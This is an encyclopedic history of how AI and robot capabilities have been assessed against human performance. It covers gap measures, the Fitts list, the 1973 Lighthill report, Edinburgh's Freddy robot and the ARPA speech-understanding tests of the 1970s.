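# Assessments of what robots and AI systems could do, from the 1970s to 2026

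## What a capability survey is and how the gap to human performance is measured

A capability survey is a report on what machines could do at a stated date. It may be based on published research, experts, manufacturers, tests, or a mix of these. Governments, research agencies and economists have asked for these reports since the 1970s, to help them decide how to fund research or to learn which jobs and skills machines might affect.

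Capability surveys vary widely in scope. Barrow (1979), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a state-of-the-art report from the research institute SRI International, covered a whole field and had to begin by defining it, which Barrow thought usually produces something vague. Nof and Fisher (1982), in *Analysis of robot work characteristics*, covered only industrial robots, the reprogrammable arms that move parts or tools in factories. They took the robots' abilities from a survey of 282 then-current models and compared them with similar human characteristics. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, compares AI and robots with people across nine areas of ability, including language, reasoning and social interaction.

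All of these describe the state of the art, meaning the best performance that any system has shown by a given date, even if only in a laboratory. Greer (1988), in *A Method for Estimating and Controlling the Cost of Extending Technology*, a study for the US Navy, quotes a stricter definition from Dodson and Graver (1969). They defined the state of the art in concept as the highest technical accomplishment achievable at a point in time. In practice, they counted only what completed development programmes had achieved, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards what engineers could have achieved but did not. They also pictured the state of the art as a surface rather than a point. An aircraft designer can trade speed against load without any advance in technology. The state of the art advances when the designer can have more of one without giving up some of the other. Martino, whose 1985 work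 Greer also reviews, found that newer power transistors performed better than older ones on some combinations of characteristics and worse on others.

A survey differs from a forecast, though one document may contain both, and one part can stay accurate much longer than the other. Greer gives the example of Gordon and Munson, who in 1981 measured the performance of computers introduced between 1951 and 1980, using an index built from speed, cost of computation and memory size. They also fitted an S-shaped growth curve to the results and forecast from its ceiling that computers could become at most about 25 percent better than the IBM 3033, a mainframe of the time. Greer calculated that by 1988 the leading computers had improved on the IBM 3033 by 4,340 to 6,200 percent on the same index.

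A capability survey assesses what machines can do, not how many are in use. Sales and installations also depend on prices, wages, regulation and habit, so a machine that does a job well may still sell poorly. The OECD indicators show where AI could technically perform key tasks in a job, but not whether employers will adopt it, which also depends on economic, regulatory and ethical barriers.

### From one demonstration to routine use

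Saying that a machine "can" do a task may mean that it did so once in front of an audience, that it does so dependably in a laboratory, or that people rely on it every working day. These claims differ greatly, partly because reliability falls quickly as a job gets longer. If a robot performs each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). A film of one successful run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

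Current AI systems have a similar problem, since the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a complex task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities, lists this randomness among the main sources of uncertainty in test scores. The OECD requires "robust and reliable" performance, so one lucky success is not enough. Its ratings apply to the field as a whole, however, and any single system may lack part of the rated ability.

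Routine use exposes a system to dirt, interruptions, worn parts and unusual requests, which laboratory tests can leave out. Burnell and colleagues therefore say that their kind of testing cannot replace trials on the actual work a system is meant to do. Since the 1970s, NASA has graded the progression from the laboratory to routine use with its technology readiness levels, which now run from 1 to 9 (most mature).

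### Ways of compiling a survey

The simplest method is to read the published research. This literature is broad, but researchers publish successes more readily than failures, firms withhold some results, and two papers on the same ability may use quite different test conditions.

Survey compilers convene experts to fill gaps in the evidence and judge the value of published results. The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists, and relied on expert judgement most for abilities that lack formal tests, such as creativity and social interaction. Greer thought nothing could replace expert judgement in choosing which characteristics of a technology to measure. But a different panel might have reached a different view, and outsiders cannot check a panel's judgement by repeating it, as they could with a test.

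Questioning firms or collecting their specifications provides figures on products that customers can buy. This approach misses unreleased laboratory systems, and manufacturers have an incentive to quote their best numbers. Data sheets may also omit some of the most useful facts. Greer reviews a study in which Knight wanted to compare 120 computer systems on computing power, equipment cost, reliability and communications cost. Knight dropped reliability and communications cost because they depended too much on the individual installation.

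A sponsor can also specify requirements in advance, such as a weight to lift, a tolerance and a maximum failure rate, and then test whether a system meets them. This gives a clear answer only about the requirements the sponsor thought to include. A contest puts several systems, or a system and a person, through the same event. Builders lose some control over the conditions, which is good, but one event is a small sample and the rules may reward tactics that are useless elsewhere. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) warn in *Leveling the Playing Field*, a paper on matches between people and game-playing programs, that researchers and third parties are liable to exaggerate such results.

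A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the same comparison can be repeated every year. If the tasks are public, the answers may have been in an AI system's training data. Quirks of format can also raise or lower scores. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (what a system knows about its own abilities). Experts can also combine mixed evidence by rating current systems on a capability scale, an ordered set of described levels. These ratings are easy to read, but the step from level 2 to level 3 need not be the same size as the step from level 3 to level 4.

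### What "human level" can mean

A human baseline is the human performance, measured or assumed, against which a machine is compared. The size of the gap depends on whose performance is used. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which sets out a test for artificial general intelligence, uses a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces a scale with thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales use average people and others use experts.

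The choice of human comparison group can by itself determine whether a system appears capable. Most adults cannot translate a contract from Japanese, so a mediocre translation program would rank near the top of the general population but near the bottom of professional translators.

Many baselines also rest on thin evidence. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, reviewed published claims that software had outperformed people. For some, they could not find how many people had taken the test, how the researchers had recruited them or how much their scores varied. One claim about image classification relied on a single human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, now asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they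 were recruited and any differences between the human test and the machine's.

Comparisons between machines and people usually use accuracy, but speed also matters. Burnell and colleagues point out that a program that takes six hours to fix a coding bug is much less useful than one that takes a minute. A self-driving car must likewise spot a hazard in time to act on it. Cost is hard to measure because purchase price and cost of use can move in opposite directions. In the airliner data that Greer reviews, airframes became more expensive over the years for a given level of technology, while the cost of carrying one seat for one mile fell. The range of tasks matters as well, since a person who does one task badly can usually do many others.

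The remaining choice is the conditions under which machines and people are compared. Factory robots have often worked in structured environments, where engineers arrange for objects, lighting and positions to vary little. A robot that matches a worker there may fail at an ordinary bench, where the worker would have no trouble. Identical conditions can also be unfair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that image classifiers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people answer more freely, and that human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze while a digital image may be sharp throughout. He proposes giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or fitting the task to each. He is concerned with competence, meaning what a system knows, rather than performance, meaning what it does in a given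 test. The distinction matters for comparing minds, but an employer who wants parcels sorted has less use for competence that never appears in performance.

Comparisons can also make a machine seem further from human performance than it is. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", in which critics score a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do.

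### Three measures of the gap

With a baseline in hand, the gap can take the form of a number. Three measures are common:

- error ratio = machine's error rate ÷ human error rate
- time ratio = machine's completion time ÷ human completion time
- task share = number of tasks the machine does at human standard ÷ number of tasks in the set

An error ratio or time ratio of 1 means parity, and anything below 1 favours the machine. The error ratio has no value if the people made no errors. The task share runs from 0 to 1 and depends on where the compilers set the "human standard". (A recent relative of these measures, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.)

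The three can give different results for the same machine. The following example uses invented figures. A trained clerk and a machine each attempt ten jobs at a parcel desk, 100 times per job. The times are averages for one attempt.

| Job | Clerk's errors in 100 | Machine's errors in 100 | Clerk's seconds | Machine's seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a printed label | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Count the items in a box | 18 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
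| Check a packing list against stock records | 16 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Find a mistyped postcode | 23 | 3 | 20 | 2 |
| Read a handwritten label | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Lift a soft bag from a pile | 1 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Tape a torn carton | 2 | 4 | 35 | 75 |
| Pack fragile goods | 3 | 5 | 50 | 90 |
| Judge whether a damaged item is saleable | 6 | 7 | 20 | 5 |
| Untangle a strap | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | 240 | 240 |

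The clerk makes 80 errors in 1,000 attempts and the machine makes 40, half as many, so the error ratio is 0.5. Both take 240 seconds to do the ten jobs once, so the time ratio is 1, or parity. But if "human standard" means making no more errors than the clerk on a given job, the machine meets it only on the top four jobs. It falls short on the other six, so its task share is 0.4.

Small decisions about the calculation matter as much as the choice of measure. If the compilers average the ten jobs' error ratios instead of pooling all the errors, the result is about 1.25, and the machine now looks worse than the clerk. If they tolerate three extra errors in 100, the task share rises from 0.4 to 1. A depot that handles mostly soft bags would want to weight the jobs differently. With only 100 attempts per job, a difference between four errors and five could easily be due to chance, which is why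 Burnell and colleagues want an estimate of uncertainty with every score.

### The Fitts list

An early systematic comparison of people and machines used no numbers. It appeared in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, an 84-page report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951 and wrote with nine colleagues for the US Air Navigation Development Board. The report examined how people and machines should divide the job of controlling air traffic in future. One page held eleven short statements about which of the two did better at what, and engineers have cited them ever since as the Fitts list.

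Six statements described people as better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Five described the machines of the day as better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

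Read literally, the Fitts list is a rule for giving each function to whichever performs it better, human or machine. Its compilers, however, wrote of "present-day machines" and added that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also doubted that a person who merely watched an automatic system could take over successfully when it broke down. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) argues that later engineers overlooked these warnings.

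Critics have objected that the list leaves out tasks that people and machines both do well or that neither does well, and that automation changes the human job rather than only removing part of it. Some entries are also out of date. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers could by then learn general rules from examples and, under certain circumstances, recognise faces better than people. They still defended the list as an approximation of how designers divide work in practice. Fitts had turned against it by 1962, when he called attempting to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well, so the human side of the list showed only what psychologists did not yet understand.

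## The Lighthill report on artificial intelligence, 1973

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence as a whole to help it decide which researchers to support. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, and he had no background in AI. He concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises and that its central part, which he called the building of robots, was failing.

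### Why the council asked an outsider

The council wanted a general view of AI because grant applications were increasing and came from several disciplines. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), by an archivist at the Royal Society, adds that the council doubted whether British AI was delivering what researchers had promised. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, were also asking for expensive American computers. Howe, who led one of the Edinburgh groups, gives a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). He recalls that the council acted because it had heard how badly the senior staff at Edinburgh were getting along.

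The council presented the report as independent, but the historian Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the council gave Lighthill an early steer. Agar also found that Lighthill claimed expenses for thirty-nine whole days of work, at £12.60 a day.

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey, dated July 1972, and comments from four other scientists. Lighthill said he had spent two months reading and talking and writing to researchers, and he called the result only a "highly personal view". He listed about fifty people whose writings or remarks had helped him. Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, objected that leading Americans were on the list only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie wrote that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He also implied that Lighthill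 had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots.

### Three categories

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in jobs such as reading printed characters, translating, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models of the brain or mental processes and compared them with experimental results.

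The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that imitated a human ability without doing useful work, so a chess program was a robot. He thought the main possible justification for this work was that it could supply ideas to categories A and C and link them. If it did not, A belonged with engineering, C with biology and psychology, and AI was not a single field.

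Agar traces this demand to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found a precedent for Lighthill's categories in an earlier report to the same council, in which Michie had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

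The American computer scientist John McCarthy thought that Lighthill's categories left out the main subject. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he described that subject as the structure of information and of problem solving, studied apart from any application and from how brains solve problems. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors.

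Two contributors to the council's volume made similar objections. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research, aimed at finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. The bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, he argued, is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence, although he admitted that the theory was still primitive.

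The other two commentators were closer to Lighthill's view. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, called artificial intelligence a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He denied that useful by-products could justify category B, since several programming ideas that Sutherland credited to AI had come from elsewhere. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh, wanted researchers to say whether a project was technological or scientific and, if scientific, which science would gain. He thought the sciences of thought and perception would, and suggested calling them "cognitive science". But he sympathised with Sutherland's case for basic research.

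Lighthill's verdict on B depended heavily on how he defined it. He could credit a useful program to A, and one that explained something about people to C. Sutherland noticed this problem and complained that Lighthill seldom made clear which researchers belonged in which category.

### The verdicts

Lighthill was harshest about robots with cameras and hands. They needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. He called the engineering needed to coordinate eye and hand "repellingly formidable", although the goal was only to match what an octopus can learn. Sutherland replied that these machines were scientifically useful because they ran into such trouble. Researchers had not realised how messy most visual input was, or how much processing it required, until they gave computers raw camera images.

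On other kinds of perception, Lighthill reported good progress with printed characters, though they had proved surprisingly difficult. Handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Speech recognition worked only with a very small vocabulary, and he considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". (ARPA, a US defence research agency, was paying for a new speech project at the time.)

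Machine translation was the most notorious disappointment, and Lighthill relied on a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which had found very little useful result from enormous spending. He admired one language program, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, carried out commands to stack them and queried any command that was ambiguous or impossible. But it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a handful of blocks, and Lighthill doubted that the method would extend to wider subjects. He thought the program was valuable mainly for what it suggested about human language, which put the benefit in category C. Sutherland pointed out that Winograd had built on ten years of work in category B.

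In game playing, Lighthill rated the best chess programs at "experienced amateur standard", like county club players in England, and said masters beat them easily. He credited the programs' strength to people, who had worked out how to score a position, while the computer only looked a few moves ahead at great speed. McCarthy disagreed, arguing that experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than scoring the final positions, and that programs usually went wrong because they had never looked at the right line.

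Lighthill's favourable examples all used detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. One was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from measurements of its fragments. But he considered general-purpose problem solving "as remote as ever".

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general cause for these disappointments, the combinatorial explosion, which is the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. He described it in terms of the number of ways to group items of knowledge. A program with 20 facts can choose 1,140 different groups of three. With 200 facts it can choose 1,313,400, so ten times the knowledge gives more than a thousand times as many groups.

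The same thing happens when a program plans ahead. If it has *n* choices at each step and looks *r* steps ahead, there are *n^r* possible sequences. Suppose that a program has ten choices at each step and can check a million sequences a second:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 second |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 2.8 hours |
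| 15 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 | about 32 years |

If each step multiplies the work by ten, a computer a thousand times faster would manage only three more steps in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that general methods, such as trying to prove theorems from logical rules alone, would still fail on better hardware.

The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for where to look first. Needham's examples were to look for a letter from the council in the file marked "SRC", and to travel from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going first to London. Such rules can fail, but they save a lot of searching. If a heuristic leaves two choices at each step instead of ten, fifteen steps give 32,768 sequences, which the program in the example could check in about 0.03 seconds, although the best sequence may be among those it never checks.

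Lighthill considered AI's need for heuristics a setback because people had to supply them. Sutherland thought this was beside the point, since learning how to express knowledge so that a machine could use it was a large part of the research. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program devise its own heuristics. He and McCarthy both said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. They disagreed with Lighthill about whether researchers could find ways around it for large bodies of knowledge. Sutherland thought nobody could tell in 1972, and neither side had evidence to settle it.

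### Measuring AI against its own promises

Lighthill judged AI research mainly by what researchers had said they would achieve. He titled his review of the evidence "Past disappointments" and reported that most people in the field felt let down by the previous 25 years. Sutherland answered that wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of the work, and that a visit to the main American laboratory would dispel any impression of gloom. Lighthill had anticipated part of this objection, and thought the comparison fair because some scientists were still making such forecasts. Respected researchers had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

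Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control methods, performed better than human pilots, and the British authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that radio signals guided this system to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear, and that AI would be needed to land on an unmarked dirt strip with cows and potholes. In the terms used for factory robots, the landing system worked in a structured environment.

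Lighthill referred to human ability only occasionally, mainly when rating chess programs and in his remarks about eye and hand. He gave no human error rates or completion times to compare with those of AI programs, so a reader cannot calculate the usual measures of the gap. Chess was the exception because players already had recognised standards. It was also the only subject on which a critic, McCarthy, had bet money. He stood to lose £250 if programs had not passed the amateur level by 1978.

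McCarthy thought the field was partly to blame. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what can be learned from it. He thought AI had been only moderately successful.

### What Edinburgh's robot could do

Freddy, a robot at Edinburgh, shows how far the work that Lighthill dismissed had come. It had a mechanical hand with touch sensors, two television cameras and a table that moved beneath them. Barrow and Brown (1973), in *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System*, first reported its assembly work with three colleagues, and the team gave fuller figures in a journal article in 1975. (Barrow later wrote the 1979 survey of AI for SRI International.)

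An operator tipped a heap of wooden parts onto the table. Freddy looked for a part it recognised, picked it up and laid it in a standard position. If it saw only a heap, it tried to pull out a piece that stuck up. If that failed, it grabbed the heap halfway up, and as a last resort it pushed its hand through the pile to scatter it. Once all the parts were laid out, Freddy put them together by touch alone, following a fixed sequence of instructions.

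Freddy could build a toy car, a toy ship or a set of rings on a peg, and it succeeded about nine times in ten. Showing it half a dozen new parts took about two hours, and programming the assembly took about four more. The parts had to be rigid, light in colour and small enough to lift, and the table was dark so that they stood out. Freddy could recover from accidents while sorting the parts but not while assembling them.

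Freddy was also very slow. Barrow and Brown put the time to find and assemble the parts of one toy at an hour or two. For a mixed heap containing both the car and the ship, the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* gives about 16 hours and attributes this to the robot's slow movement. The second job was harder, though that may not explain the whole difference. Neither source gives a time for a person, but an adult would presumably need only minutes to assemble the car, which had seven parts. According to National Museums Scotland, the designers wanted Freddy to perform a few tasks much as a five-year-old would, and found that they had underestimated a five-year-old's abilities.

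The team reported these results after Lighthill had finished writing, so he can't have ignored them, although he could have looked at the earlier robot work. The results would probably not have changed his mind about human levels of skill, but they cast doubt on his categories, because Freddy was both a research robot and a step towards automatic assembly. Lighthill considered factory assembly one of the most promising parts of category A, and he expected robots built for such practical work to move into that category.

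### The effect on funding

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and he supported work in categories A and C. His report still did serious damage to AI in Britain, though accounts differ on how much. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research quickly dried up. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who had joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, blames Lighthill's report for a drastic reduction in funding across the world.

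Howe describes a loss of confidence that lasted a decade in Britain and was weaker in the United States, but he also describes a good deal of research that continued. In the ten years after the report, Edinburgh researchers developed an influential version of the Prolog programming language, studied automated mathematical reasoning and built computer systems for teaching schoolchildren. The museum dates Freddy's retirement to 1980. This record fits a severe cut to some kinds of work better than a complete halt, but Howe and Bushell give no grant totals from before and after the report to confirm this.

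The quarrels at Edinburgh make the report's effect harder to isolate. One of the department's three leading figures had already left in 1970. In 1974 a university committee recommended a single new department, with Michie in a separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He was defending his own work, and few of those who had lost support would have agreed. In the same year Needham, who had sided with him in the symposium, co-wrote a review that called for more staff and better facilities at Edinburgh.

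Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for information technology research. Howe's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. He attributes the recovery to practical successes, particularly expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to a narrow problem. Lighthill had singled out this approach as the one that worked.

### Which judgements held up

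Lighthill was right about the near future of general-purpose AI. He reported that most observers thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and manage a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. None appeared, and the optimists who had written to him with predictions for the 1980s and 2000 were wrong. He declined to speculate beyond 2000, so later general-purpose systems don't contradict his forecast.

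Some of Lighthill's more specific doubts proved wrong. By the late 1990s postal services were using machines to read handwritten addresses. In 1997, within the 25 years that his forecast covered, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue still relied on rapid search and on human knowledge of how to score a position, much as Lighthill had described. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any person by playing against itself, without a human scoring rule. The combinatorial explosion remained, but programs had learned which lines were worth examining, the problem that Sutherland had called unsolved.

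His forecast that AI would split apart is harder to judge. He expected automation to join engineering and brain modelling to join biology and psychology, while category B lost prestige and then money. In Britain the report helped cause that loss, so the outcome is weak evidence that he foresaw it. Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed very much as he had forecast. Edinburgh closed its Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1998, but did so by merging it with the departments of cognitive science and computer science.

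## Speech recognition tests, from ARPA's 1971 targets to claims of human parity

The speech project that ARPA was funding when Lighthill wrote his report had numerical targets, which nine scientists drew up in 1971 before the work began. Over the next five years, ARPA spent $15 million on systems that might meet them, according to Lea's 1977 paper *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*. Lea was then reviewing the project for ARPA and the US armed services.

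### Targets fixed in advance

By the start of the 1970s, machines could recognise single words with moderate success if the speaker paused between them. Continuous speech is harder because people run words together and pronounce a word differently depending on the words around it. In *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey for NASA, Gevarter (1983) guessed that continuous speech was about ten times as difficult to recognise as separated words.

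The 1971 group wanted a system that could follow continuous speech from several cooperative speakers in a quiet room with a good microphone. Speakers could use a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but they had to keep to one subject and an artificial grammar. The system could adapt slightly to each voice. It had to understand at least 90% of the sentences and take at most a few times as long as the speaker took to say them.

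The time limit assumed a very fast computer. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives its speed as 100 million instructions a second, which allowed about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. Reddy, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University built two of the competing systems, called the plan highly ambitious because almost nobody had experience with continuous speech.

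None of the targets referred to a human listener. A system could meet every target and still fall well short of human performance, since misunderstanding one request in ten would be unacceptable in a telephone clerk.

### Words and requests

ARPA's 90% figure referred to speech understanding, which means working out what the speaker wants, rather than speech recognition, which means identifying the words the speaker said. A system can sometimes work out what a speaker wants even if it gets a few words wrong.

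HEARSAY-II, one of the Carnegie Mellon systems, searched for documents about AI. It turned each spoken sentence into a database query, and its builders counted the sentence as understood if a perfect transcript would have produced the same query. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that it got at least one word wrong in 19% of the test sentences but produced the wrong query for only 9%. If it heard "show us" instead of "show me", for example, it would presumably find the same documents.

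HEARSAY-II divided speech recognition among separate programs, each using one kind of knowledge, such as how syllables form words or how words form phrases. The programs wrote possible interpretations to a shared memory called a blackboard, where other programs could extend or reject them.

Carnegie Mellon's other system, HARPY, stored every sentence it could accept as a path through one large network of sounds. The network for the document task had 15,000 nodes and took a computer 13 hours to build. HARPY worked through each sentence from left to right, keeping only the best-matching path and those that matched the sound almost as well. It usually checked only about 3% of the network, but it could not recognise a sentence that its builders had not allowed for.

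### The results of 1976

Four systems reached the final tests. Besides the two from Carnegie Mellon, there was HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), which the research firm BBN built to answer questions about travel budgets, and a data-retrieval system from the System Development Corporation (SDC). Erman and colleagues reproduce these results from a 1979 review by Lea:

| System | Test sentences | Branching factor | Requests understood | Million instructions per second of speech |
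|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARPA's target | – | – | over 90% | about 300 |
| HARPY | 184 | 33 | 95% | 28 |
| HEARSAY-II | 22 | 33 | 91% | 85 |
| SDC's system | 54 | 105 | 24% | 92 |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 44% | 500 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that could come next at each point in a permitted sentence. If the grammar allows only "help" or "show" after "please", the system has two words to choose between, however large its vocabulary. These choices multiply over a sentence. HEARSAY-II's test sentences averaged seven words. With 33 possible words at each of seven positions, there are about 43 billion sequences (33^7). With 196, there are about 11 million billion (196^7), or some 260,000 times as many.

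HWIM's 44% is therefore not directly comparable with HARPY's 95%, although both systems had vocabularies of about 1,000 words. HWIM also had no training sentences from its speakers, while the Carnegie Mellon systems had 20 from each. These figures don't show how HARPY would have performed on HWIM's travel-budget task. HARPY clearly did better than HEARSAY-II, as it was faster and more accurate on the same task and test data. HWIM was likewise more accurate than SDC's system, despite having a higher branching factor, but it needed over five times as much computing.

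Lea wanted a measure that would show whether a score of 50% on a hard task was better or worse than 95% on a much easier one. The branching factor, which is the average number of words that could come next, is only a rough guide to difficulty. When Erman and colleagues tested HEARSAY-II on several artificial languages, it misunderstood 11.8% of sentences in one with a branching factor of 36, but 20.6% in two others with branching factors of 17 and 27. They suspected that most of the choices in the first language came at a few points, which made the rest of each sentence easy.

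The number of test sentences matters too. HEARSAY-II's 91%, which Gevarter rounds to 90%, represents 20 out of 22 sentences, all spoken by one man. That result is consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 29%, and one more mistake would have put the system below the target. HARPY's result is much firmer because it failed on only about nine of 184 sentences, spoken by three men and two women, which suggests a true error rate between about 2% and 9% for those speakers.

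### Whether the project succeeded

Lea reported that HARPY had "substantially met" the goals at its demonstration in September 1976. Reddy went further, calling the project one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction had come true on time and within budget. His group had made progress since its first system, from 1972, which got 69% of sentences wrong across a range of tasks.

Gevarter wrote in 1983 that the project "did not result in a useable speech understanding system". The systems were too slow and too restricted, and they needed too much computing.

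Both judgements are fair, because the targets did not require a usable product. HARPY needed less than a tenth of the computing that the 1971 group had allowed, but a computer running one million instructions a second would still have taken 28 seconds to process each second of speech. Its accuracy also varied with conditions. Reddy reports that HARPY got 2% of words wrong when people read strings of digits. With settings meant to suit any speaker, the error rate rose to 7% across 20 people, half of them new to the system. Over the telephone it was as high as 11%.

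The early assessments mostly came from people with a stake in the project. Reddy and Dennis Klatt, who published a long review of the project in 1977, had been among the nine scientists who set the targets. Lea had worked on the project as a contractor before he reviewed it. These ties may help explain why outsiders were less impressed by the HARPY result, though they don't make the result doubtful.

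Gevarter still ranked the project among the most significant in the history of AI. IBM adopted HARPY's search method, and researchers in other areas of AI borrowed the blackboard from HEARSAY-II.

### Seven recognisers on the market

Customers could already buy simpler machines that recognised words without trying to understand requests. Texas Instruments, which was also working on speech recognition, tested seven of them on 20 words. These were the ten digits and ten commands, including "start", "stop", "erase" and "rubout". Gevarter gives the results, from a 1981 article by George Doddington and Thomas Schalk:

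| Recogniser | Price in 1981 | Words mistaken for others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verbex 1800 | $65,000 | 0.2% |
| Nippon Electric DP-100 | $65,000 | 1.2% |
| Threshold Technology T-500 | $12,000 | 1.4% |
| Interstate Electronics VRM | $2,400 | 2.9% |
| Heuristics 7000 | $3,300 | 5.9% |
| Centigram MIKE 4725 | $3,500 | 7.1% |
| Scott Instruments VET/1 | $500 | 12.6% |

The worst machine made 63 times as many substitutions as the best. If errors on different words are independent, the Verbex would transcribe a ten-digit number correctly about 98% of the time, and the Scott only about 26% of the time. The Nippon Electric machine cost over five times as much as the Threshold and did only slightly better, so price was an imperfect guide to performance. The Verbex was the only machine that didn't need training on each user's voice.

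This was a much better comparison than ARPA's, because every machine was tested on the same vocabulary. But the table counts only substitutions, in which the machine reports the wrong word. A recogniser can also reject a word and ask the speaker to repeat it, so a machine that rejected many words could score well here and still be annoying to use. The choice of words also mattered. Doddington and Schalk thought that similar sounds caused more trouble than a large vocabulary, and the names of letters are particularly easy to confuse.

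In 1982 the best products for short strings of connected words recognised about 50 words and had to be trained on the user's voice. They could process up to 90 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary speech. Recognisers in factories were at least 98% accurate, and hundreds of installations were working successfully. Even so, a 2% error rate at 90 words a minute would mean nearly two mistakes a minute. No firm sold a true speech-understanding system, and Gevarter did not expect one, or automatic dictation, before about 1990.

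### Word error rate

For continuous speech, researchers needed a score that covered missing and extra words as well as wrong ones. They settled on the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose someone says, "Please send the blue folder to Maria before noon Friday." The machine writes, "Please send the new blue folder to Mario before Friday." It has inserted "new", replaced "Maria" with "Mario" and left out "noon". That makes three errors in ten spoken words, or a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the machine inserts enough words.

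Scorers first have to decide which differences count as errors. For example, a person may write "25" where the reference transcript has "twenty-five", so researchers usually convert all the transcripts to a standard form.

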